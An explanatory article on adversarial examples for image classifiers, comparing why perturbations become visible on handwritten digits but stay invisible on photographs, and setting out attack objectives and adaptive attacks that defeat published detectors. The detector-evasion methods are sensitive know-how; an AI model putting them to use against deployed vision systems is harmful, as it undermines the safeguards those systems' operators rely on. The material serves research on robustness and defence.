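# Why adversarial changes are invisible in complex images and easier to notice in simple ones

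## Images, small changes and two thresholds

A classifier is a program that gives an image one label, such as "panda" or "7", from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. For every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see but that made a neural network give a different label.

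People sometimes notice the alteration, though. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley reported that attacks built to evade detectors began to show on handwritten digits but stayed invisible on small colour photographs. Possible explanations include the number of pixels in the photographs, what a classifier learns from them, and their texture, which can hide small changes from the eye. To explain the difference, a factor must affect either the size of change that fools the classifier or the size of change that a person can see.

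### An image as a point in space

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, one for each pixel. One step on that scale is a grey level. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Reading the numbers in order turns the grid into a list, and a list of n numbers fixes a point in a space of n dimensions, where n is the ambient dimension of the image. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes one grey level about 0.004.

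A neural-network classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. This divides the space of images into regions. The surface between two regions, where the two highest scores tie, is called a decision boundary. To change the label, an adversarial change must move the image across a boundary.

For example, a four-pixel image might have the values 120 and 110 in its top row and 100 and 106 in its bottom row. A toy classifier computes a score by subtracting the sum of the right column from the sum of the left, and outputs "left" if the score is above zero and "right" otherwise. The left column sums to 220 and the right to 216, so the score is 4 and the label is "left". Subtracting one grey level from each left pixel and adding one to each right pixel lowers the score to 0 and flips the label. Brightening all four pixels by one level is a change of the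 same size, but the score stays at 4.

The perturbation is the difference, pixel by pixel, between the altered image and the clean one. In the successful attack it is (−1, +1, −1, +1). Its size depends on the ruler:

- The L2 distance is its Euclidean length: square the entries, add them, take the root. Here that gives √4 = 2.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, here 1.
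- The root-mean-square (RMS) change is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values, here 2/√4 = 1.

An attacker could also have reached the boundary by darkening only the top-left pixel, but that would have required a change of 4 grey levels, which gives an L2 distance of 4, an L-infinity distance of 4 and an RMS change of 2. Spreading the change over every pixel that affects the score makes it smaller by all three measures.

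### Following the gradient

With the toy classifier, the attacker can work out the right direction from the rule, which is to lower the pixels that count for "left" and raise the ones that count against it. Nobody can extract such a rule from a network with millions of internal numbers, but the gradient provides the same information for small changes to the current image. It lists, for each pixel value, how fast the classifier's error would grow if that value rose a little. The calculation that engineers use to train networks produces the whole list at once.

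The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses only the signs in that list. It moves every value by the same amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

altered image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

The L-infinity distance is then ε. In the best-known demonstration from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a step about as large as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

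A single large step can overshoot or go astray, since the gradient changes from place to place, so later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went further and searched for the smallest perturbation directly. Their attack minimises

size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and f is a penalty that falls to zero only once the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants. The constant c sets how much the penalty weighs against the size, and they look for the smallest c that still succeeds. At the end they round every value to a whole grey level, because an image file cannot hold fractions of one. Rounding hardly matters for crude attacks, but their perturbations were small enough for it to spoil some results, and they then had to repair these by adjusting one pixel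 value at a time.

### Digits, thumbnails and photographs

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Content | Pixels | Values per image | Labels | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet (challenge subset) | photographs, colour | commonly 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.2 million |

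MNIST images are mostly blank. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that each digit fits into a box of 20 by 20 pixels inside the 28 by 28 field. At least 384 of the 784 values are therefore exactly 0, the background value, and the strokes leave much of the box empty as well. The original scans were pure black and white, and greys appeared only when software smoothed the edges of the strokes during resizing. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the images as "essentially binary", with each pixel recording ink or no ink.

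CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Each image consists of 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and researchers shrink and crop them to suit the network. The 224 by 224 pixel format goes back to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced AlexNet. Inception v3, the network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels.

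A digit image is simpler than a photograph in several ways. It has fewer values and fewer tones, and large areas of it are perfectly flat. Images of the same digit also vary less than photographs of the same kind of object. Two 7s differ in slant and stroke, while two photographs of a dog can differ in breed, pose, lighting and background. Variation within a class grows again from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, where, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016), the object may be small, cut off or partly hidden. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) records that ImageNet's builders wanted this variation and told annotators to accept pictures regardless of clutter, occlusion or the number of objects in view.

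These properties rise together from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, so we cannot tell which of them matters by comparing datasets. Image size confuses the 2017 comparison a little less than it might seem to, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 1.3 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, or 3.9 times as many values when colour is counted. But the classifiers also differ. In the 2016 experiments, the MNIST network was right on 99.5% of test images and the CIFAR-10 network on 80%, and Carlini and Wagner warn that results from different models are not directly comparable. Separating the causes requires an experiment that changes one property and keeps the others fixed. For instance, enlarging digits to the size of photographs adds values without adding content.

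The difference in size also makes raw distances misleading. With target labels picked at random, the same L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet, but the change per pixel was smaller on ImageNet. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.33 is an RMS change of about 1.5 grey levels, while 0.96 spread over the 268,203 values of an Inception image is about half a grey level. An RMS change below one level is possible because many values can stay exactly as they were.

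### How much fools the classifier

The minimum adversarial distortion is the smallest perturbation that changes a given classifier's label for a given image. For the four-pixel image, it is 2 in L2 distance, which is the score of 4 divided by the L2 norm of the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), also 2. The same division works for any classifier that only compares a weighted sum of pixels with a cutoff.

Researchers usually cannot compute the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes a neural network's classification, but they can bound it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, since the smallest perturbation can be no larger than one that worked. A lower bound comes from the winning score's lead over each rival. If that lead cannot shrink faster than some rate L per unit of distance, then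 no perturbation shorter than the lead divided by L can close it. Finding a good value for L is hard, so most published figures are upper bounds from attacks.

If an attack leaves visible marks, the classifier may be hard to fool, or the attack may be a poor one. On some tests, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fooled the same classifiers with perturbations several times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks.

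Many experiments instead fix a budget ε and measure how often the classifier is still right when an attacker may use any perturbation within it. This accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose minimum adversarial distortion exceeds ε.

### How much a person sees

The visibility threshold is the smallest perturbation a person can notice in a given image under given viewing conditions. It is much harder to define precisely than the other threshold because it depends on the screen, viewing distance, viewing time and task. For example, someone who can flip between the clean and altered images will notice smaller changes than someone who sees only the altered one.

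Visibility is also a matter of degree. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against vision-language models, includes a test in which people sorted 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. Some of those flags must have been guesses, and people also misjudged clean images more often at 8 levels, so neither figure marks a sharp cutoff. Any single threshold depends on how often people must notice a change for it to count as visible.

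A second test in the same paper shows that changes held to the same limit can differ in how visible they are. Participants saw images from four attacks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16 grey levels, and had to pick the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Since the limit was the same, the pattern of the change must account for much of the difference. Carlini and Wagner had already conceded that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity."

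An author's claim that a change is invisible is also weak evidence without tests on human viewers. *SCOOTER* (2025), a benchmark with more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings, tested "unrestricted" attacks, which do not have to stay within a small distance of the original. Earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible, but people easily told the altered images from authentic ones.

### Comparing the two

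An attack is invisible when the perturbation it needs is below the visibility threshold. To explain why attacks are invisible in photographs but visible in digits, one must therefore show either that the minimum adversarial distortion is lower in photographs or that the visibility threshold is higher. Visual masking, the loss of visibility of a pattern that lies on strong texture or contrast, would raise the visibility threshold. Adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it, raises the minimum adversarial distortion. The two quantities can be compared fairly only if they use the same distance measure and refer to the same kind of pattern, as the four attacks at 16 grey levels show.

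A change can be far above the visibility threshold without causing the classifier to make a mistake. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

For the same reason, the definition of an adversarial example should preferably leave out invisibility, although usage is divided. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) requires only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake, while *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues call that a common misunderstanding in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). The definition would not have suited their experiment, which tested whether adversarial examples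 could mislead people who saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, because a change that alters what a person sees cannot be imperceptible to that person. They used perturbations of 32 grey levels, which they chose to be noticeable on the screen. Requiring invisibility would also exclude altered digits in which people can notice the change.

A change is perceptible if a person can notice it, and detectable if a program can tell the altered image from clean ones. Papers often blur this distinction, and Carlini and Wagner wrote "undetectable" in 2016 for changes too small to see. They could make a classifier give an ImageNet photograph any label they liked by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which people can't see. A program might still detect the change, even without the clean original for comparison, by looking for statistical traces the attack leaves. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues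 (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that detection is easy as long as the attacker must commit to a method first, because a fixed method produces a fixed distribution of images and the defender can train the program on samples from it.

An adaptive attack removes that advantage because the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to fool both the classifier and the detector. This is a stricter requirement than fooling the classifier alone, so the smallest perturbation that meets it is at least as large. If the detector forces the perturbation above the visibility threshold, it makes the attack visible to people, even if it doesn't measure anything that people see.

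## What was observed on digits and on photographs

Around 2017 many researchers turned to detecting adversarial examples, because nobody had built a classifier that labelled them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten detectors from seven recent papers with an adaptive attack designed for each. Eight of the detectors increased the perturbation needed to fool them by at most about a third, and several did not increase it at all. On MNIST digits, however, two detectors nearly doubled it, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that people could begin to notice changes of that size. On CIFAR-10 photographs the strongest detector increased the perturbation by a larger factor, yet they judged the altered photographs indistinguishable from the originals. They left out ImageNet because earlier work had shown that its classifiers were even easier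 to attack.

### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

The 2017 attack builds on the search for a smallest perturbation that the same two researchers had published the year before. For a clean image x, an altered image x′ and a target label t, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest rival score − score of t, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second measures how far the target label's raw score, or logit, falls below the highest score among the other labels. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a 7 as a 1, and the network gives "7" a score of 12 and "1" a score of 9. The second term then starts at 3c and shrinks as the gap between the two scores narrows.

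The number κ sets the confidence of the misclassification. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once the target label's score matches the highest score among the other labels, so the search ends at the decision boundary. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the score for "1" is 5 higher than any other, which pushes the image deeper into the region for "1". This takes a larger perturbation, but the image is more likely to fool other networks as well. That helps an attacker who can't inspect the defender's network and has to develop the attack on a substitute.

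The search must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and search over w instead. A distance of 1 therefore corresponds to a single pixel changing from black to white.

To evade a detector, they give the search something further to satisfy. The two detectors that mattered most on digits required different additions:

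- Kernel density estimation compares the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer with the activity that training images of the same label produce. It flags an image that lies too far from them. The attack adds a penalty that vanishes once the altered image scores as more typical than half of the training images. It first finds an ordinary adversarial example and then starts a second search from there.
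- Dropout randomization runs the classifier many times, each time with a random half of its units switched off, and flags images on which the outputs disagree. The attack draws several of these thinned networks and looks for one perturbation that fools them all. It succeeded 98% of the time.

### The size of the changes

Carlini and Wagner report the average L2 distance for each case. The RMS column below converts it to grey levels per value.

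| Dataset | Detector to evade | Mean L2 distance | RMS change (grey levels) | Growth over no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 2.05 | 19 | |
| MNIST | dropout randomization | 3.68 | 34 | 1.8 times |
| MNIST | kernel density estimation | 3.81 | 35 | 1.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.169 | 0.8 | |
| CIFAR-10 | network reading the classifier's inner layers | 0.227 | 1.0 | 1.3 times |
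| CIFAR-10 | dropout randomization | 1.1 | 5 | 6.5 times |

Dividing an L2 distance by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the RMS change per value, and multiplying that by 255 converts it to grey levels. A digit has 784 values, so an L2 distance of 2.05 is an RMS change of 2.05/28 = 0.073 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 18.7 grey levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55.4, so a distance of 0.169 becomes 0.003, or 0.8 grey levels. Without a defence, the attack changes digits 12 times as much as photographs when measured by L2 distance, and 24 times as much per value.

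Visibility depends on the absolute size of a perturbation rather than its growth relative to an earlier attack, so a rise of less than twofold can show on digits while a much steeper one stays hidden on photographs. On digits, evading the kernel density detector adds about 16 grey levels to a perturbation of 19. On photographs, evading the dropout detector adds about 4 to a perturbation of less than one. Even after growing more than sixfold, the perturbation on photographs is only about a quarter of the size needed to attack digits with no detector.

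Carlini and Wagner describe the increase on CIFAR-10 as a factor of five, without stating the baseline. A distance of 1.1 is 6.5 times the undefended 0.169 and 4.8 times 0.227, but the 0.227 already includes a detector. They may have divided by the wrong number, or their undefended baseline for this test may have been about 0.22. A summary table in an earlier version of their paper gives the increase from dropout on CIFAR-10 as only 95%, which would make the distance about 0.33 and the RMS change 1.5 grey levels. Under all of these readings, the change on photographs is still far smaller than the change on digits.

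The numbers also leave open whether people notice changes more easily in digits than in photographs. If we accept the verdicts, an RMS change of 35 grey levels is above the visibility threshold on digits, or close to it, and a change of 5 is below the threshold on photographs. The threshold on photographs could then be 10, 30 or 60, so it could be lower than the threshold on digits, equal to it or higher. The 2017 result would be the same if people spotted changes equally well in both kinds of image, so most of what needs explaining is why such a small change fools the classifier of photographs.

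### How far to trust the comparison

The judgments about visibility are the weakest part of the evidence. Carlini and Wagner based theirs on looking at a figure of sample images. They did not show the images to observers, fix a viewing distance, or test whether someone could pick out an altered digit without the clean one beside it. Their remarks on digits are also slightly inconsistent. They write that a distance of 3.81 "begins to allow humans to notice" the attack, but in the earlier version of the paper, they call the images that evade dropout, at 3.68 on digits, "often indistinguishable from the originals". The two distances differ by about one grey level RMS. The pattern of the change may differ between the two attacks, or the line between visible and invisible may be that rough.

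An RMS change averages over the whole image, so it doesn't show whether a perturbation is concentrated in one part. If a change of 35 grey levels RMS is confined to a quarter of the pixels, the RMS change within that quarter is 70. The mean distance also doesn't show how much the distance varies between images, and some digits are much easier to turn into another digit than others.

The comparison also depends on the detector. Kernel density estimation required the largest change on digits but no extra change on CIFAR-10, so its digit result has no counterpart among the photographs. Only dropout raised the distortion substantially on both datasets, which makes it the fairest basis for comparing them. An attacker who had to practise on a substitute network needed slightly more distortion against dropout on digits, 4.23 or 39 grey levels RMS, to fool the real network 98% of the time.

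The classifiers also differed between the datasets, as they had in 2016. The digit classifier was a standard convolutional network that got 99.4% of test images right, and the photograph classifier was a 32-layer residual network (ResNet) that got 91.5% right. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the gap in distortion arises because photographs are harder to classify, which makes it easier to push the classifier into a mistake, but they did not test this.

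### The same gap in other measurements

Carlini and Wagner had already found the same gap in 2016 with other classifiers, so it does not depend on one pair of networks. They used three attacks, each of which minimised a different measure of the change to the image. The figures below are averages for randomly chosen target labels.

| Attack minimises | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
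| L2 distance, as RMS change | 16 grey levels | 1.5 grey levels | 0.5 grey levels |
| L-infinity distance | 41 grey levels | 3.3 grey levels | 1.5 grey levels |
| Number of pixels changed | 16 (2% of the image) | 13 (1.3%) | 410 (0.5%) |

By every measure, fooling the digit classifier requires the largest change relative to the size of the image. The RMS change for MNIST is about 11 times that for CIFAR-10 here, compared with 24 times in 2017, so the ratio depends heavily on the networks and on how the attacker picks the target.

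The changes were easier to see on digits than on photographs. In their 2016 samples, Carlini and Wagner could not tell any CIFAR-10 photograph altered by the L2 or L-infinity attack from its original. On digits, they could see a few of the changes, most clearly when the attack turned a 7 into a 6. They could also see the changes on digits when the attack altered as few pixels as possible. This attack can change each chosen pixel by any amount, so it can leave bright dots that are easy to see on a blank background.

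The most extreme result comes from ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner reported that they could make the network assign any label by flipping only the lowest bits of the pixel values. Flipping the lowest bit raises an even value by one grey level and lowers an odd value by one, so 120 becomes 121 and 121 becomes 120. Their tables support a slightly weaker claim, because some of the targeted attacks must have changed more than the lowest bit. The mean L-infinity distance was 0.004 (one grey level) when any wrong label would do, 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for a random target, and 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) for the label the network considered least likely. Even a change of two or three levels is only about a fifteenth of the smallest L-infinity change that fooled the digit network on average.

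Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had measured the gap even earlier in *DeepFool*, using an attack that succeeds if it produces any wrong label. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image. For each rival label, it takes the difference between the original label's score and the rival's, and divides it by the length of that difference's gradient. The result would be the exact distance to the boundary between the two labels if that boundary were flat. DeepFool steps to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes, usually in fewer than three steps.

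They then divided the L2 length of the perturbation by the L2 length of the image itself:

| Dataset | Network | Errors on clean images | Perturbation relative to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 1% | 20% |
| MNIST | fully connected | 1.7% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 22.6% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet | CaffeNet | 42.6% | 0.27% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 0.19% |

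Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe ImageNet perturbations 1,000 times smaller than the image, but their averages correspond to a factor of roughly 370 to 530.

Dividing by the length of the image inflates the relative change for digits, because a mostly black image has a small length for its number of pixels. If a tenth of a digit's pixels are white and the rest black, its RMS brightness is about 81 grey levels, compared with 128 for an evenly mid-grey photograph. That would inflate the figure for digits by a factor of 1.6. The two LeNets, which are small convolutional networks of the same family, differ by a factor of nearly 7, so most of the gap would remain after correcting for this. The L-infinity results avoid the problem because the researchers divide them by the brightest value in the image, which is usually high in both digits and photographs. The two LeNets again differ by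 a factor of nearly 7, with a relative change of 0.10 on digits and 0.015 on CIFAR-10.

Networks were easier to fool on datasets that were harder to classify, but the pattern reversed within CIFAR-10 and within ImageNet, where the network that made fewer errors was easier to fool. On MNIST, the minimum adversarial distortion differed almost twofold between two networks of similar accuracy tested on the same digits. This distortion must therefore depend partly on the network and its training. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their networks for five more rounds on DeepFool's adversarial examples, the perturbation needed to fool the digit networks grew by about half.

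Some of these older distances are loose upper bounds on the true minimum. When Carlini and Wagner ran DeepFool beside their own L2 attack, DeepFool's average distance was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, while their attack's was 1.36 and 0.17. The better attack therefore raised the ratio between the two datasets from about 2.5 to 8. Their CIFAR-10 average is lower partly because it includes images that the network already got wrong, which need no change.

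### Customary limits

When experimenters fix an L-infinity limit in advance, the usual limits follow the same order as the measured distortions. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) uses the usual limits of 0.3 for MNIST (about 77 grey levels) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (8 grey levels). The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255 (4 grey levels), both for training robust classifiers and for ranking them on the public leaderboard RobustBench, as in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

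The limit for MNIST is demanding for the defender because it allows an attack to turn a black background pixel a distinct dark grey. Adversarial training has still produced digit classifiers that withstand such attacks. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) lists a model by Madry and colleagues that was still right on 88% of digits under the best attacks at this limit. Fooling that model on most digits therefore takes a change of more than 77 grey levels in at least one pixel. So a better-trained classifier, like a detector, can force an attack on digits into the visible range.

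A customary limit is a convention, not a measured threshold of visibility, and researchers use different limits for the same images. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) allows changes of up to 8 grey levels in its ImageNet experiments, twice the leaderboard's value. The attacks in those experiments must carry over from one network to another, which is harder than fooling a network whose gradients the attacker can read.

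*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses L2 limits of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. These allow nearly the same RMS change per value, 2.3 and 2.0 grey levels respectively, because an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

### Figures for newer classifiers

Accuracy at a single perturbation limit leaves out most of the information about minimum distortion. Scionis and colleagues recover more of it by running a collection of attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation, and keeping the smallest one found for each image. They tested 20 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and 10 robust ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 images each. For each classifier, they plot the share of images it still labels correctly as the allowed perturbation grows. The curve drops at the smallest successful perturbation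 found for each image, so it shows the full spread of distortions, which a mean would hide.

The curves of different classifiers can cross. One classifier may withstand small changes on nearly every image but fail on most of them once the changes are slightly larger, while another misclassifies some images after small changes but still classifies the rest correctly after larger ones. When Scionis and colleagues moved the L2 limit on CIFAR-10 away from its customary value, 17 of the 20 classifiers shifted by at least five places in the ranking. The claim that photographs need smaller perturbations than digits is likewise about typical images, and it can be false for particular pairs of classifiers and images.

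The mean distances available for recent ImageNet networks come from weaker attacks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports three attacks that see only the label a network outputs, not its scores or gradients. They ended at a mean L2 distance of about 5.6 on a vision transformer and 10 to 11 on a Swin transformer, which is an RMS change of roughly 4 to 7 grey levels in a 224 by 224 pixel image. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception, the older ImageNet network, with a change of about 0.16 grey levels when they accepted any wrong label. An attacker without gradients finds the boundary by trial and error and usually ends much farther from the original image than the boundary's nearest point, so these figures don't show that transformers are 25 or more times as hard to fool.

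Adversarial training changes the perturbations that fool a network, on photographs as well as on digits. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and finds that the perturbations that fool the adversarially trained network seem more meaningful to people. One altered picture in this comparison, with a perturbation of L2 length 1.2, is still clearly a horse. This doesn't show that the perturbation is invisible, since a viewer can recognise the horse and still notice the alteration.

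## Why detectors that work on digits fail on photographs

A detector is a program that labels an image clean or adversarial. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a program that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%.

Carlini and Wagner first tried most of their ten detectors against an unadapted attack, which fools the classifier and ignores the detector. The adaptive attacks that followed defeated the detectors on both datasets, so the difference between digits and photographs is clearest in the unadapted tests:

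| What the detector examines | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The image, using a second network | 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms |
| The classifier's inner layers, using a second network | no rate given | 81% caught, 28% false alarms |
| Principal components of the image | works | no detectable difference |
| Principal components of the inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false alarms | 56% caught, 40% false alarms |
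| Statistics of a whole batch | fails with 100 images | fails with 10,000 images |
| Density in the last hidden layer | works | fails |
| Disagreement under dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught |

### Second networks

Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" label to the classifier and retrained it on clean and altered images together. Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell altered images from clean ones. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both detectors and tested them on digits. Grosse's detector caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and Gong's caught 98%.

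On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of clean photographs. At those rates, a detector given 10,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, would flag 70 adversarial images and 3,960 clean ones. Neither research group had claimed that its method would work on photographs.

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) proposed a second network that takes the output of the classifier's inner layers as input instead of the image. On CIFAR-10, it detected 99% of the examples from two older attacks, including the fast gradient sign method. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of the examples from their own attack, with a false alarm rate of 28%. A detector can therefore appear to work well on photographs if the test uses a weak attack.

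An adaptive attack can defeat a second network used as a detector by treating "adversarial" as one more label. It searches for an image that scores higher on the target label than on any other, including "adversarial". On digits, the attack succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion.

### The blank border of a digit

Principal component analysis describes images by how they differ from one another. For MNIST, it treats each image as a point in 784 dimensions and finds the direction in which the training images spread out most. Each later direction is the one with the most spread among those at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to a total of 784. An image's components are its positions along these directions. The early components vary a lot from image to image, and the last ones hardly vary at all.

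Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that the late components of adversarial examples were unusually large. To check this, Carlini and Wagner averaged the absolute size of each component over clean digits and over altered ones. The averages matched for the early components but differed sharply for the late ones, so a program could recognise altered digits from the late components alone.

This difference comes from the blank border around each digit. A pixel that is 0 in nearly every training image adds almost nothing to the variance, so the analysis puts it in the last components. The last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack makes small changes all over the image and raises some border pixels slightly above zero. Clean digits almost never vary at the border, so even a tiny change stands out there, and the detector is in effect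 checking whether the border is blank.

CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the components of clean and altered photographs. Even on digits, an attacker can evade the detector by changing only the early components. Bhagoji and colleagues had tried to make such attacks harder by giving the classifier only the early components. Their most robust version kept 25 components, but it was easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network with no defence.

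Li and Li applied principal components to the classifier's inner layers instead. Their detector is a chain of simple classifiers that accepts an image only if every classifier in the chain does. The table gives the rates for only the first classifier in the chain, which did badly on both digits and photographs. The whole chain would have rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean photographs.

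### Typical digits and typical photographs

Kernel density estimation comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), by Feinman and colleagues. For an image x with a given predicted label, let h(x) be the list of numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer:

density(x) = average over training images s with that label of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Each training image contributes a number between 0 and 1. An identical image contributes 1, one at distance σ about 0.37, and one at 3σ about 0.0001, so only close neighbours count. The detector flags an image if its density is below a threshold. An altered 7 that the classifier labels "1" should have a low density because it produces different activity inside the classifier than real 1s do.

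This worked on digits, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial example had a higher density than its original 80% of the time. When an attack made the classifier label a cat photograph "dog", the altered photograph usually resembled the training dogs more closely than the original resembled the training cats.

If the detector flags an altered photograph, either the original also falls below the density threshold, which makes it a false alarm, or the altered version has a lower density than the original, which happens only 20% of the time. Whatever the threshold, the detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 20 percentage points. With 5% false alarms, the detector would catch at most a quarter of the attacks.

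Carlini and Wagner think the method works on digits because it resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its closest training examples. Earlier work had found that a similar classifier resisted attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner did not test why the method fails on photographs. Photographs with the same label may be so varied that many clean ones look unusual for their class.

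### A detector that did better on photographs

Feinman and colleagues proposed dropout randomization as a complement to density. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, density exposes images far from their class, while dropout exposes images in regions where the classifier has little confidence. The dropout detector measures the disagreement between its randomly thinned runs as follows:

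uncertainty(x) = average of ‖output‖² − ‖average output‖²

Suppose there are two labels, and half of the runs output (1, 0) while the other half output (0, 1). Every output has a squared length of 1, but the average output, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared length of 0.5. The uncertainty is the difference, 0.5. If all the runs agree, it is zero.

With 30 runs per image, this detector caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's unadapted attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10, so adversarial changes are not always easier to detect in simple images.

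They connect the result on photographs to how poorly those attacks carry over to other networks. Switching off units produces a slightly different network on each run. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that carries over to another network must be about four times as large as one that does not, so the smallest successful perturbations often fail when the network changes.

The dropout detector still caught 60% of the examples from their first adaptive attack. The detector's uncertainty measure depends on the classifier's output probabilities, which change too unevenly to guide the search. They succeeded when they used the raw scores of several thinned networks instead. An attack may therefore fail because its search objective was badly chosen, even when the detector is weak.

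*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) gives another counter-example. Its detector checks for raw scores that an attack has pushed too high. It can detect an estimated 26% of possible adversarial examples on MNIST and 75% to 89% on ImageNet, depending on the network. These estimates come from a formula, not from counts of detected attacks.

### Removing tones from an image

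*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) introduced a detector that simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. One way to simplify the image is to reduce the number of tones. To keep i bits per value, the program multiplies each value, which lies between 0 and 1, by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. One bit leaves only black and white. Four bits leave 16 tones, spaced 17 grey levels apart, so a change of two or three levels usually disappears in the rounding.

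The classifier outputs a list of label probabilities for the original image and another for the squeezed image. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. The sum is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different label each time. The detector flags the image if the sum exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that the detector flagged at most about 5% of the clean calibration images.

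Other squeezers smooth the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark dots. Non-local means averages patches that look alike, even if they are far apart.

| Squeezer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tones (1 bit), detection rate | 90% | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Two tones (1 bit), threshold | 0.0005 | 1.9997 | 1.9942 |
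| 2 × 2 median filter, detection rate | 87% | 84% | 82% |
| Best combination, detection rate | 98% | 85% | 86% |
| Best combination, false alarms | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

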